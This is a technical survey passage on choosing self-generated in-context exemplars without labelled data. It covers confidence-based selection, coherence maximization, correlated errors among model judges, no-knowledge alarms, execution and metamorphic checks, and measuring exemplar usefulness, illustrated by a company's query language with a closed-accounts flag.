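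In one case, COSP lowered GPT-3's accuracy on the GSM8K arithmetic problems from 10.2% to 8.7%. The problems were so hard for that model that most of the chosen exemplars were wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness when there are few possible answers. If a model answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, at least six of seven samples will agree on about one question in eight. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the entropy of GPT-3's answers had almost no relation to whether they were right.

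Majority voting doesn't work for a summary or a translation, because two samples are almost never identical. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (USP; Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a different measure of confidence for each of three kinds of task and picks the exemplars that score highest.

- For classification, the model answers once, and a program reads the probability P(c) that it assigned to each label c. The score is the sum of P(c) log P(c) over all labels, which is highest when the model puts nearly all the probability on one label.
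- For short answers, the score is −H, computed from six samples.
- For long answers, the score is the average ROUGE between all pairs of the six samples. ROUGE measures how much of their wording two texts share.

(Both papers print the formula for H with the opposite sign from the one that their methods need.)

Selecting exemplars by confidence alone would fill the prompt with whichever label the model favours, so for classification USP picks roughly the same number for each label. For long answers, it discards exemplars with unusually high scores. In many of those, the model had continued the text instead of summarising it as instructed, using nearly the same words every time, so the samples agreed closely even though they were all useless.

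USP needs only 64 unlabelled inputs per task. The table compares the exemplars it selects with exemplars drawn at random from the same self-generated pool. The first three rows show results from PaLM-540B, and the last shows results from PaLM 2-M. Scores are ROUGE for summaries and percent accuracy for everything else.

| Tasks | No exemplars | Random choice from the pool | USP | Real exemplars |
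|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 68.2 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Short answers | 52.4 | 58.9 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Summaries | 19.3 | 19.6 | 24.9 | 26.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 49.5 | 52.0 | 54.2 | 60.4 |

For classification and short answers, most of the improvement came from having any self-generated exemplars, and choosing the confident ones added less than two points. The choice accounted for nearly all of the gain only for summaries, which were tested on just two datasets. USP also helped most on tasks where the model was unsure on average. Those tasks have the most room for improvement, but their exemplar pool is also likely to contain more mistakes.

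### Hundreds of self-generated exemplars

COSP and USP put a few exemplars in the prompt. *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* tests whether the approach still works with hundreds or thousands. Its published version, *Many-Shot Scaling of In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Demonstrations* (Gu, Zou and colleagues, July 2026), describes "consistent scaling behaviors", whereas the earlier version claimed a scaling law.

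The method first has GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini answer a large set of unlabelled inputs, usually with up to 16 real exemplars in the prompt, and gives each answer a confidence score. The score can be a number the model writes, the share of ten samples that give the most common answer, or a measure based on the probabilities of the words in the answer. A filter then keeps roughly the tenth of the generated exemplars with the highest confidence. Finally, the model answers new inputs with the real exemplars and a varied selection of the kept ones in its prompt.

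Using self-generated exemplars that passed a confidence filter improved on the real exemplars alone by a relative average of 9.9% across 16 datasets for classification, translation and reasoning. Without the filter, the self-generated exemplars performed worse than the real ones in 20 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. The share of samples that agreed was the best confidence score for classification, though it takes ten calls per input. A confidence number generated by the model worked better for translation.

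These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers report each task at whichever number of exemplars did best, on test sets of 200 items or fewer. A user without labelled test data can't find the best number, which matters because performance on classification usually peaked at 500 to 1,000 exemplars and then fell. With real labels, performance kept rising past that point, so the length of the prompt didn't cause the drop. The researchers suspect that errors in the exemplars add up.

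They also compared confidence with a perfect filter, which kept only exemplars whose final answers were correct. With GPT-4o-mini, the perfect filter made no difference on a task about geometric shapes and added 2 points in mathematics. It helped most on GPQA, the task that relies most on specialist knowledge, where it raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 42.4% to 54.5%.

A second version of the method, IterPSD, feeds accepted exemplars back into the prompt to label the next batch. This improved results on classification tasks by up to 6.8% but gave no consistent gain in translation. In the experiments, at least half of each new batch had to be chosen for variety, because choosing only inputs similar to those already labelled made the exemplars too alike and biased later answers. For the query language, a loop like this could start with a few queries that ignore closed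 accounts and end with hundreds, because each one makes the next more likely.

### Internal coherence maximization

Voting treats every question separately. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), which looks for agreement between the answers to different questions. ICM starts with a set of claims, such as "this solution to this problem is correct", and searches for the true and false labels that fit together best. A user could apply it to the exemplars by turning each one into the claim that its query answers its question.

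ICM scores a whole set of labels at once:

U = α × (sum over all claims of log P(label | all other labelled claims)) − (number of contradictions)

The first part of the score, mutual predictability, measures how well the model predicts each label when its prompt contains the other labelled claims as exemplars. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum of the natural logarithms is −0.42. If one label fits badly and gets 0.2 while the others get 0.8, the sum is −2.28. The second part counts pairs of labels that can't both hold, such as two different answers to one arithmetic problem that are both marked correct. It is needed because a set in which every label is "true" is also very predictable.

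Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one that already has a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
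4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. This helps the search escape from a poor set of labels.

The separate repair in step 3 is necessary because contradictions carry little weight in the score. One contradictory pair, counted in both orders, lowers U by 2. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, so a fall of only 0.04 in the sum of logarithms lowers U by the same amount.

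The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on ICM's labels. The table compares these models' accuracy, in percent, with that of models fine-tuned on other labels. The last column uses benchmark labels for the first three tasks and crowdworkers' labels for the fourth.

| Task | ICM's labels | Majority of ten GPT-4o answers | Given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
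| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| Which of two authors is a man | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 |
| Which of two replies is better (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 |

People got only about 60% on the task about authors, so ICM drew on something in the model that human labels would not have supplied. ICM's labels also made better exemplars than labels with the same number of errors placed at random, a difference that precision doesn't capture. The mistakes in a self-consistent set apparently do less harm, perhaps because they follow a pattern the model already has.

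Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM had to fail. They counted a poem as good if it mentioned the sun, and had ICM label which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connects a poem's quality with the sun. The company's rule about closed accounts is just as arbitrary given what the model has learned.

### How much of the result is due to coherence

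Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues analysed ICM and found that much simpler methods came close to it on the same datasets. For each method, they measured how much it closed the performance gap between using no exemplars and using many correctly labelled ones. Exemplars with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap. Another method closed 83% to 100% by labelling some claims, using those as exemplars to label more, and removing contradictions after each round. These datasets mostly test whether a model has recognised which task it is doing, and exemplars can show it the task even when their labels are wrong.

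Another weakness of the TruthfulQA result is that the rule against contradictions used the true labels, as Shrivastava and colleagues report. The rule forced two answers to the same question to share a label whenever they were both true or both false. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow, which are all wrong. If the model correctly labels one of them false, the rule forces it to label the others false too. A user without true labels couldn't write such a rule.

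Reproducing ICM was also difficult. With the published code and the original settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled 256 claims. A user without ground-truth labels would not know when to stop. Wen and colleagues report that one of their team had replicated the findings with separate code and a different model, so the problem may be in the published code. ICM is also slow, because every step requires predictions for all the labels so far.

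Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. ICM maximises a closely related quantity. They prove that, among methods that prefer answers which are easy to compress, the best worst-case guarantee comes from measuring coherence with the model that best approximates the process behind the true answers. The supervision therefore comes from the model's training text, and coherence can bring out an answer when that text contains it or something like it.

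The theory also explains why a consistent misconception scores as well as knowledge, which is the main flaw of these methods. Suppose one rule for labelling the company's queries counts a query as correct if it has the right city and date, and a second rule also requires it to exclude closed accounts. Both rules are consistent, and the labels under either can predict one another. The model will probably find the first rule's labels more predictable, because that rule is simpler and matches the ordinary meaning of the questions. The constraint that two different answers can't both be true doesn't help, because it is false for the question about Leeds and would force ICM to reject two of the three valid queries.

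Starting the search with a few expert labels may not prevent this. Wen and colleagues got about the same average accuracy on TruthfulQA whether they started from correct or random labels, because later steps can overwrite the first labels. A user would have to stop the search from changing the expert's labels, and include enough of them to make the rule about closed accounts clear.

### Stress tests of methods without labels

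In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested methods of this kind on harder data. They did not run ICM. The closest method they tested was bootstrapping, which uses a model's labels from one round as exemplars in the next. The others included probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity.

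The first experiments added a feature to the data that might be more prominent to a model than truth. Each arithmetic problem came with one right and one wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Accuracy fell more when the added feature was more prominent. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points with the character's agreement, less than 5 with extra punctuation in one of the solutions, and less than 2 with a change of tense.

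Something similar happened with features already in the data. For a set of politicians' statements, the task was to label factual correctness. Nearly every method, including bootstrapping, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, even though the prompt stated clearly what the labels should mean. For a set of online comments, the task was to label sexual content, but most methods labelled toxicity instead, though bootstrapping did not.

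The researchers also varied the share of examples that were correct or harmless. If most of a user's exemplars are correct, a method that looks for two contrasting groups may not find them. They used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious, and measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where chance is 50%. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method without labels scored above 75%. With the larger of two models, a probe trained on labelled examples of an easier task reached 87%. On arithmetic problems, however, some probes did as well or better when every solution in the training set was wrong, which the researchers did not expect.

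Finally, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, mixed arithmetic problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the arithmetic and middling ones to the opinions. All of the methods were as confident, or nearly as confident, on the opinions as on the arithmetic, and bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. The researchers concede that such a mixture is unrealistic. But a pool of exemplars can easily contain questions that the company's conventions don't settle, and high agreement on those would show only that the model tends to answer them the same way.

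Combining several probes, or adding labelled data from an easier task, helped in some tests but not reliably.

### Several judges that make the same mistakes

Using different models as judges is the obvious way to reduce the effect of one model's biases. Suppose three judges each have a true acceptance rate of 0.9 and a false acceptance rate of 0.3. The table applies these rates to the pool of 1,000 queries, 600 of them correct. In the rows with shared errors, all three judges accept the same 120 wrong queries, but their mistaken rejections are independent.

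| Rule | Wrong acceptances | Correct accepted | Incorrect accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | – | 540 | 120 | 82% |
| At least two of three accept | Independent | 583 | 86 | 87% |
| At least two of three accept | Shared | 583 | 120 | 83% |
| All three accept | Independent | 437 | 11 | 98% |
| All three accept | Shared | 437 | 120 | 78% |

As with running one check several times, requiring all three to accept backfires if they share their errors.

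Real models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

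Choosing judges from different companies reduces this only a little. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. As models improve, a panel of the best ones may therefore offer less variety than it seems to, although the errors they share become rarer.

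These rates measure m, the probability from the previous section that judge and author make the same mistake when both are wrong. With m = 0.6, a judge that uses its own answer as the reference improves the pool only if it answers more than 37.5% of the questions correctly. Kim and colleagues also scored models against a judge's answers instead of the true ones. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they counted shared mistakes as correct. They underestimated stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong.

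### The effective number of judges

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for how much information correlated measurements contain. Suppose n judges each make an error with the same variance, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is then 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be if they were independent. The panel is worth this many independent judges:

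n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten judges and a correlation r of 0.21, this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind soon helps very little. A hundred would be equivalent to about 4.6 independent judges, and the total would stay below 1/r, or about 4.8, however many were added.

The formula describes the average of the judges' scores, so it is only a rough guide to how often a majority vote is right. It also assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated. Even when the average correlation is moderate, the judges may all make the same errors on one kind of question. Ten judges might make independent errors about dates but all accept every query that ignores closed accounts, in which case the effective number of judges for closed accounts is one. Because r is a correlation between errors, measuring it requires expert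 labels for at least some of the exemplars.

### Weighting judges without labels

With at least three judges, a user can in principle work out which are better from their verdicts alone. For each pair of judges i and j, take the share of exemplars that both accept, and subtract the share that both would accept if their verdicts were unrelated, which is the product of their acceptance rates. The result is the covariance, c_ij. If the judges' errors are independent once it is fixed whether the exemplar is correct, then

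c_ij = p(1 − p)(t_i − f_i)(t_j − f_j)

Here t_i and f_i are judge i's acceptance rates. Three judges give three such equations. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third isolates one judge:

c_12 × c_13 / c_23 = p(1 − p)(t_1 − f_1)²

Suppose t − f is 0.6 for one judge, 0.5 for a second and 0.2 for a third. With p = 0.6, the covariances are 0.072, 0.0288 and 0.024, and the calculation for the best judge gives 0.0864, which is 0.24 × 0.6². The user doesn't know p, but it affects every judge equally, so the user can recover the ratio of 6 to 5 to 2 without any labels and give the better judges more weight in a vote.

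This method needs strong assumptions. Each judge's error rates must be the same across the whole pool, and most of the judges must do better than chance, because the equations still hold if every t − f changes sign. The judges' errors must also be independent, which is the most important assumption. Suppose one judge has the company's manual and makes no mistakes, while two others lack it and accept the same 800 queries, 500 of them correct and 300 incorrect. Each of these two has a covariance of 0.02 with the perfect judge and 0.16 with the other. Even if the user knows that p is 0.6, the method estimates t − f as 0.10 for the perfect judge and 0.82 for the other two. The true values are 1 and 0.08, so the weighted vote would effectively ignore the only judge with the right information.

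With four judges, the user can test whether they err independently, because independence implies that c_12 × c_34 equals c_13 × c_24. A clear difference shows that some judges share errors. If the products are equal, the judges may still be responding to something other than correctness. For example, if all four respond to how plausible a query looks, and otherwise err independently, the equations hold perfectly but measure how well each judge detects plausibility. The labels that captured political leaning instead of accuracy arose in much the same way.

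### No-knowledge alarms

Disagreement supports a weaker but safer conclusion than agreement does. If one judge accepts an exemplar and another rejects it, one of them is wrong. Suppose two judges disagree on 250 of the 1,000 queries. Together they made at least 250 errors, so at least one of them made 125 or more and was right at most 87.5% of the time. If the user requires every judge to be right at least 90% of the time, at least one has failed, though the user can't tell which. This kind of test is called a no-knowledge alarm because it doesn't require knowing the right verdicts.

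An alarm can also set separate requirements for t and f, and sometimes needs only the number of exemplars that each judge accepts. Suppose every judge must accept at least 90% of correct queries and at most 10% of incorrect ones. A judge that accepts 820 of the 1,000 can meet this standard only if between 800 and 911 are correct, while one that accepts 400 can meet it only if between 334 and 444 are. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one judge is below the standard. With more judges or more kinds of verdict, a program can try every possible number of correct exemplars and check whether any would let all the judges pass.

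Unlike the weighting method, an alarm doesn't assume that errors are independent or that most judges are better than chance. It does assume that each exemplar has one right verdict and that all the judges apply the same standard. If one judge requires a count of orders from 1 March and another from 1 April, they may disagree often enough to set off the alarm, although the sales office would accept either date. The fault may be in the instructions, so the user should read some of the disputed exemplars before replacing a judge.

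The absence of an alarm is not evidence that the judges are correct. If the judges accept all 1,000 queries, they never disagree, and the 400 queries that ignore closed accounts pass too.

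## Testing an exemplar by running it or by using it

Judges that lack the same information can all accept the same wrong query. Running the query can reveal errors because the result depends on the data in the database, which provides evidence from outside the models. A correct exemplar isn't always useful, so the user can also put it in a prompt and measure whether the model then does better on other questions.

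### Four checks that need no reference

The faulty query about Leeds, which ignores the flag for closed accounts, was:

`FIND customer WHERE city IS "Leeds" WITHOUT order SINCE "1 March"`

The simplest check is to parse the query and run it on a copy of the database. This exposes syntax errors and misspelt field names. The faulty query has neither, so it passes.

The user can also test the result against stated constraints, which are properties that any correct result must have. Here, every row must be a customer in Leeds, and no listed customer may have an order dated 1 April or later, since that is the latest start date the sales office accepts. These constraints would expose a query that lists customers who have ordered since March. They can't reveal missing customers, so even an empty list satisfies both. The faulty query also passes, because the closed accounts it lists are in Leeds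 and have no recent orders. A constraint that no listed account is closed would catch the error, but only someone who knows about the flag would write it. A model that left the condition out of the query will probably leave it out of the constraints too.

Tsong Yueh Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to determine. The tester changes the input and checks that the output changes as expected, which can be done without knowing the correct output. For example, the list should grow by one if the user adds a Leeds customer whose last order was in December, and shrink by one if the user moves a listed customer to York. The faulty query passes both tests. Closing a listed account would expose the fault, but the user would again need to know about the flag to try it.

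The user can also change the question and have the model write a second query. Anyone who has ordered nothing since January has also ordered nothing since March, so everyone on the January list should also be on the March list. If not, at least one query looks wrong, though the test doesn't show which. The test can also raise a false alarm when a question has several valid answers. Suppose the January query includes customers who have never ordered and the March query leaves them out. The office would accept either choice, but the January list then has customers missing from the March list. The test can also miss an error that both queries make, such as ignoring closed accounts.

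In a round trip, a model translates the query back into a plain question without seeing the original question, and a judge compares the two. Translators have long checked questionnaires this way, and in 2024 Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin applied the idea to models that write code. A query for the wrong city would come back as a visibly different question, but for errors like the one in the faulty query, the round trip makes the pool worse. The faulty query comes back as "Which customers in Leeds have placed no orders since 1 March?", which matches the original. A correct query that ends in `AND NOT shut` comes back as a question about open accounts, so a strict judge would reject it and accept the faulty one.

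The table shows how the checks would treat five queries for the question about Leeds, assuming nobody has written a test for closed accounts.

| Query | Running it | Constraints | Changed data | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspells a field name | Rejects | – | – | – |
| Lists customers who have ordered since March | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Returns only the first ten customers | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
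| Ignores closed accounts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Correct, excludes closed accounts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | May reject |

Suppose 100 of the 400 incorrect queries in the pool have errors like those in the first three rows, and the other 300 ignore closed accounts. The first three checks would remove the 100 without removing any correct queries, and precision would rise from 60% to 67%. Failing a check is good evidence that a query is wrong, but the other 300 would pass all three, so passing is only weak evidence that a query is correct.

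### How often execution misjudges a query

If the user has a reference query, comparing its results with those of the generated query is a stricter check than seeing whether the generated query runs. But a wrong query can still return the right rows by chance. Suppose each customer on the faulty list has a 10% chance of having closed their account, independently of the others. A list of 5 customers then has a 59% chance of containing no closed accounts, in which case the faulty query returns the same rows as a correct one. The chance falls to 12% for 20 customers and about 0.5% for 50. The error is therefore more likely to go unnoticed in a small test database. The user can reduce this risk by running both queries for several cities.

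*FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) compared the execution check for SQL with human experts' verdicts and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, which corresponds to 81% agreement if half of the queries are correct. Its alternative, in which a language model judges each query with more context and more detailed criteria, reached a kappa of 0.87, or about 94% agreement on the same assumption.

On the Spider and BIRD benchmarks, models scored over 2.6 points higher on average under the new method, and their rankings changed substantially. Execution had underrated them mainly because of faulty annotations in the benchmarks, though it tended to overrate them on especially hard questions. Accidental matches may be part of the reason for the overrating, since execution also appeared to accept about a quarter of wrong queries on BIRD in the ETM comparison. All these figures are for execution with a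 reference, and checking only that a query runs should be less reliable.

### Measuring whether an exemplar helps

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define correctness and usefulness separately. An exemplar is correct if its answer is the one that the task assigns to its input. Its utility is the change it makes to the model's error rate:

utility = error rate without the exemplar − error rate with it

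A positive value means the exemplar helps. Utility, unlike correctness, depends on the model, the other exemplars in the prompt and the test questions.

To measure an exemplar's effect, the user needs questions with trusted answers, such as 50 the sales office has answered. The model answers all 50 with a fixed prompt, then again with the exemplar added. Testing all 1,000 exemplars this way takes 50,050 calls. The user should also try a few trusted answers from outside those 50 as exemplars, because a generated exemplar that does worse than those isn't needed.

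The results are noisy. Suppose that adding an exemplar changes whether the model is right on 10% of the questions, helping as often as it hurts. With 50 questions, the measured difference has a standard error of √(0.1/50), or about 4.5 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take 1,000 questions. If the 1,000 exemplars were tested on 50 questions each and none had any real effect, the best would still appear to add about 14 points by luck. The user therefore has to retest the chosen exemplars on trusted questions that weren't used to choose them.

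Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, found that such scores can be too noisy to rank single exemplars but still good enough to pick a group. They studied a model that controls a simulated robot using demonstrations in its context. For each task, they drew 60 random sets of five from 20 demonstrations, ran the robot ten times with each set, and used regression to estimate how much each demonstration contributed. The 600 runs for each task took about 8.4 hours on a graphics processor. When they computed the scores separately from two halves of the data, the two rankings correlated at only 0.14.

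Still, on new starting positions across 19 tasks, the robot succeeded 66.4% of the time with the five highest-scoring demonstrations, 55.5% with five random ones and 43.8% with the five lowest-scoring. Using the five that looked most like the scene gave 55.7%, no better than random. Li and colleagues also tested ten sets of demonstrations and kept the best, which took 100 runs and gave about two-thirds of the gain. A user of the query language could likewise compare ten complete prompts instead of scoring 1,000 exemplars.

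Users with access to a model's internal calculations can also save computation by estimating its outputs. In *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) run the model on a few prompts and calculate how its output would change if the numbers representing the prompt changed slightly. They use this to estimate the model's outputs for many other prompts without running it on them. The estimates had a relative error below 1%, and choosing exemplars took up to 37.7 times less computation. The method still needs trusted answers to compare with the estimated outputs.

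Scoring the test against the model's own unverified answers would be circular. Suppose the model writes the answers to the 50 test questions, and 20 of them wrongly include closed accounts. Without the exemplar, the model repeats its answers and scores 100%. When the user adds a correct exemplar that shows the flag, the model gets all 50 questions right. Its true accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but its measured score falls from 100% to 60%, so the user would throw out one of the most valuable exemplars in the pool. Test answers from another model would cause the same mistake if that model also ignored the flag.

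### Correct exemplars that hurt and wrong ones that don't

Qiu and colleagues tested whether correct exemplars can lower accuracy. They gave each model 32 exemplars from SST-2, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, and replaced some or all of them with edited versions. The edits reversed a review's sentiment, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and the researchers changed the label to match. Every exemplar still had the correct label, but when all 32 were edited, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

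Replacing reviews with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" did only mild damage, so the models had not simply lost track of the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model which reads many negated sentences treats the reversal as part of the rule and applies it to ordinary reviews. The damage to Llama-2-7B was small until most of the exemplars were edited, with accuracy still at 94.7% after 16 were replaced but at 72.9% after 28.

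Larger models were more stable, and the edits barely affected the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models. The pattern was similar on hard logic problems, where the researchers added distracting facts to the exemplars and shuffled the premises. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%.

Wrong labels, however, can be harmless. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-7B three exemplars whose labels were either true, written by a model, or randomly shuffled. Accuracy was the same with all three kinds of label, about 89.5% on SST-2 and 74.2% on a set of product reviews. This was a small side experiment, and the second score is oddly low, since their method reached an F1 of 97.0 on the same reviews in the main experiment. The result still fits the earlier finding that random labels closed more than half of the gap between no exemplars and many correct ones.

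In mathematics, correct exemplars seem to matter more than relevant ones. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write its own exemplars before solving a problem. On two sets of mathematics problems, its accuracy averaged 52.4% with exemplars relevant to the problem and 55.7% with random mathematics problems. They checked 50 exemplars of each type by hand and found that 62% of the relevant ones were correct, compared with 86% of the random ones, probably because the relevant problems were harder to solve.

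That comparison alone is weak evidence, because biology exemplars (54.9%) did nearly as well as the random mathematics exemplars. A third type of mathematics exemplar was correct only 72% of the time but led to the same accuracy as the type that was correct 86%. In a more convincing second experiment, Qin and colleagues moved the exemplars into a new prompt and changed only their answers. GPT-4's answers, which were mostly right, improved the results, and random numbers gave the worst results.

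*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) also reports harm from wrong exemplars, although it does not measure accuracy. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In this paper, the teacher was the same model as the student, but with a solution to the problem in its prompt. The paper measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the resulting training signal matched the change that would most increase the student's chance of success.

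For the smaller of two students, adding a wrong solution next to the correct one reduced this alignment from 0.047 to 0.019 on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short texts. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, alignment fell from 0.040 to 0.027, a drop well within the margin of error. On two of four competition math problems, the prompt with the wrong solution gave the best alignment. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that seeing a common mistake helps on hard problems. But on one of the two, that prompt led by only 0.042 to 0.040, and the student solved the other problem in 56% of its attempts, so that problem wasn't especially hard.

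Sometimes the benefit comes from writing an exemplar rather than from having it in the prompt. Gwak and colleagues saw little gain from self-generated exemplars in a fresh prompt. To check whether those exemplars were worse than the ones a model writes just before solving a problem, they moved exemplars written just before solving, unchanged, into a fresh prompt for GPT-4o. On GSM8K, this gave roughly half the gain of writing the exemplar and solving the problem in one response. On MATH, it gave less than a tenth, 0.3 points compared with 4.5. When GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step on MATH, reused exemplars lowered its accuracy from 75.4% to 72.9%. A user who plans to store exemplars should therefore test them in a fresh prompt.

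### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement may depend on what the model has to learn from the exemplar. A model can already recognize a positive review, so the exemplars mainly specify the task and the words to answer with. In mathematics, an exemplar contains a calculation that the model may imitate, including any mistakes. With a private query language, the exemplars may be the model's only source for the syntax and the closed-account flag, so their content should matter even more, but none of these studies tested such a task.

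The two experiments on SST-2 also changed different parts of the exemplar. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels of ordinary reviews, while Qiu and colleagues kept the labels correct but made the reviews unusual. If a model learns more from the inputs than from the labels, only the unusual reviews would hurt its performance. Three exemplars are much less likely than 32 to override what a model learned in training.

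In the company's case, a usefulness test can accept a wrong query. Suppose that without exemplars the model often gets the syntax wrong. It learns how to use `WITHOUT` from the faulty query about Leeds, and it scores higher on every question where closed accounts don't matter. On the other questions it would have left out the flag anyway, so the exemplar does no harm. A correct query can fail the same test if it leads the model to add `AND NOT shut` even when the question is about closed accounts.

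### Selecting exemplars by their results

Sarukkai and colleagues used measured usefulness to choose among an agent's successful attempts. Each stored attempt gets a score based on the later tasks for which the agent retrieved it as an exemplar:

Q = (sum of o × f over those tasks) / (sum of f over those tasks)

Here o is 1 if the later task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and f is the number of times the agent retrieved the attempt during that task. If the agent retrieved an attempt six times in a task that succeeded and twice in one that failed, Q is 6/8, or 0.75. The researchers ran five agents in parallel, each with its own database of attempts. For each training task, they kept only the successful attempt with the highest Q. In another version, they also replaced the worst-performing database with a copy of the best one at intervals during training.

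The table shows success rates in percent on household chores (ALFWorld), database queries (InterCode-SQL) and a game about combining elements (Wordcraft).

| Exemplars | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few written by people | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| All successful attempts added | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| Attempt with the highest Q for each task | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| The same, with weak databases replaced | 93 | 82 | 69 |

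Storing successful attempts brought most of the improvement on ALFWorld and InterCode-SQL. Selecting by Q clearly helped on Wordcraft, but its one-point gain on ALFWorld is within the noise. Q also doesn't directly measure an exemplar's utility, because it involves no comparison with attempts at the same task without the exemplar. An attempt that the agent retrieves mostly for easy tasks will score well whether it helps or not. Choosing among attempts at the same task reduces this problem, since the agent probably retrieves those attempts for similar tasks.

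The environment determined every value of o, but the company has no such signal. It could have a judge decide whether each later query was correct, but a judge that doesn't know about closed accounts would give high scores to exemplars that ignore them.

### Testing whether the reasoning carries over

Usefulness scores don't show whether an exemplar's reasoning supports its answer. Ye and colleagues test this with a method called ECI2D, which applies the same reasoning to similar problems. Suppose a model says that 2 shelves with 2 books each hold 4 books because 2 + 2 = 4. The answer is right, but the reasoning fails for 3 shelves with 5 books each, where it gives 8 instead of 15. The method works as follows:

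1. A model solves a problem and turns its reasoning into a short program. The exemplar goes no further if its answer is wrong.
2. The method finds other problems with the same structure, three in the main experiments. A model puts their numbers into the program without changing its steps.
3. A computer runs each adapted program. The exemplar stays only if enough of the results match the known answers.

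With Qwen2.5-7B, the intervention test kept 57% of the mathematics exemplars, while a filter on final answers alone kept 93%. The two filters led to almost the same accuracy on school arithmetic. On a harder set of altered problems, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 65.3%. Answer-filtered exemplars with programs reached 62.1%, so part of the gain came from including the programs, and the intervention test added about 3 points. For questions that need everyday knowledge, Ye and colleagues let a model carry out the steps that a program can't express, and accuracy on one such set rose from 80.3% to 82.6%.

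When the researchers made the test stricter by requiring five similar problems instead of three, the number of exemplars fell from 4,239 to 2,417, and accuracy on the harder set dropped to 56.3%. They suggest that the less similar problems differed slightly in structure, so the test rejected sound reasoning and left a less varied pool.

Ye and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for reasoning to be faithful, meaning that the reasoning actually produced the answer. Reasoning that contains an error will still pass if the error works equally well on all the similar problems. The model that writes the program may also silently correct a mistake in the written reasoning, so that the exemplar passes with the mistake still in its text.

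The method also needs true answers for the similar problems, which the company doesn't have. The user could still replace Leeds with York in the faulty query and run it, but the query would return a believable list that includes York's closed accounts, and nothing in the result would show that this is wrong.

### When exemplars leave the prompt

If adding an exemplar to a prompt measurably improves the results, that may be all the user needs, as long as the model, the rest of the prompt and the kind of question stay the same. But if the company publishes the pool, readers will take each query as a correct answer to its question. Someone could copy the query about Leeds and send a sales offer to people who have closed their accounts. If another team scores answers by exact match against the pool, the faulty query becomes a wrong reference.

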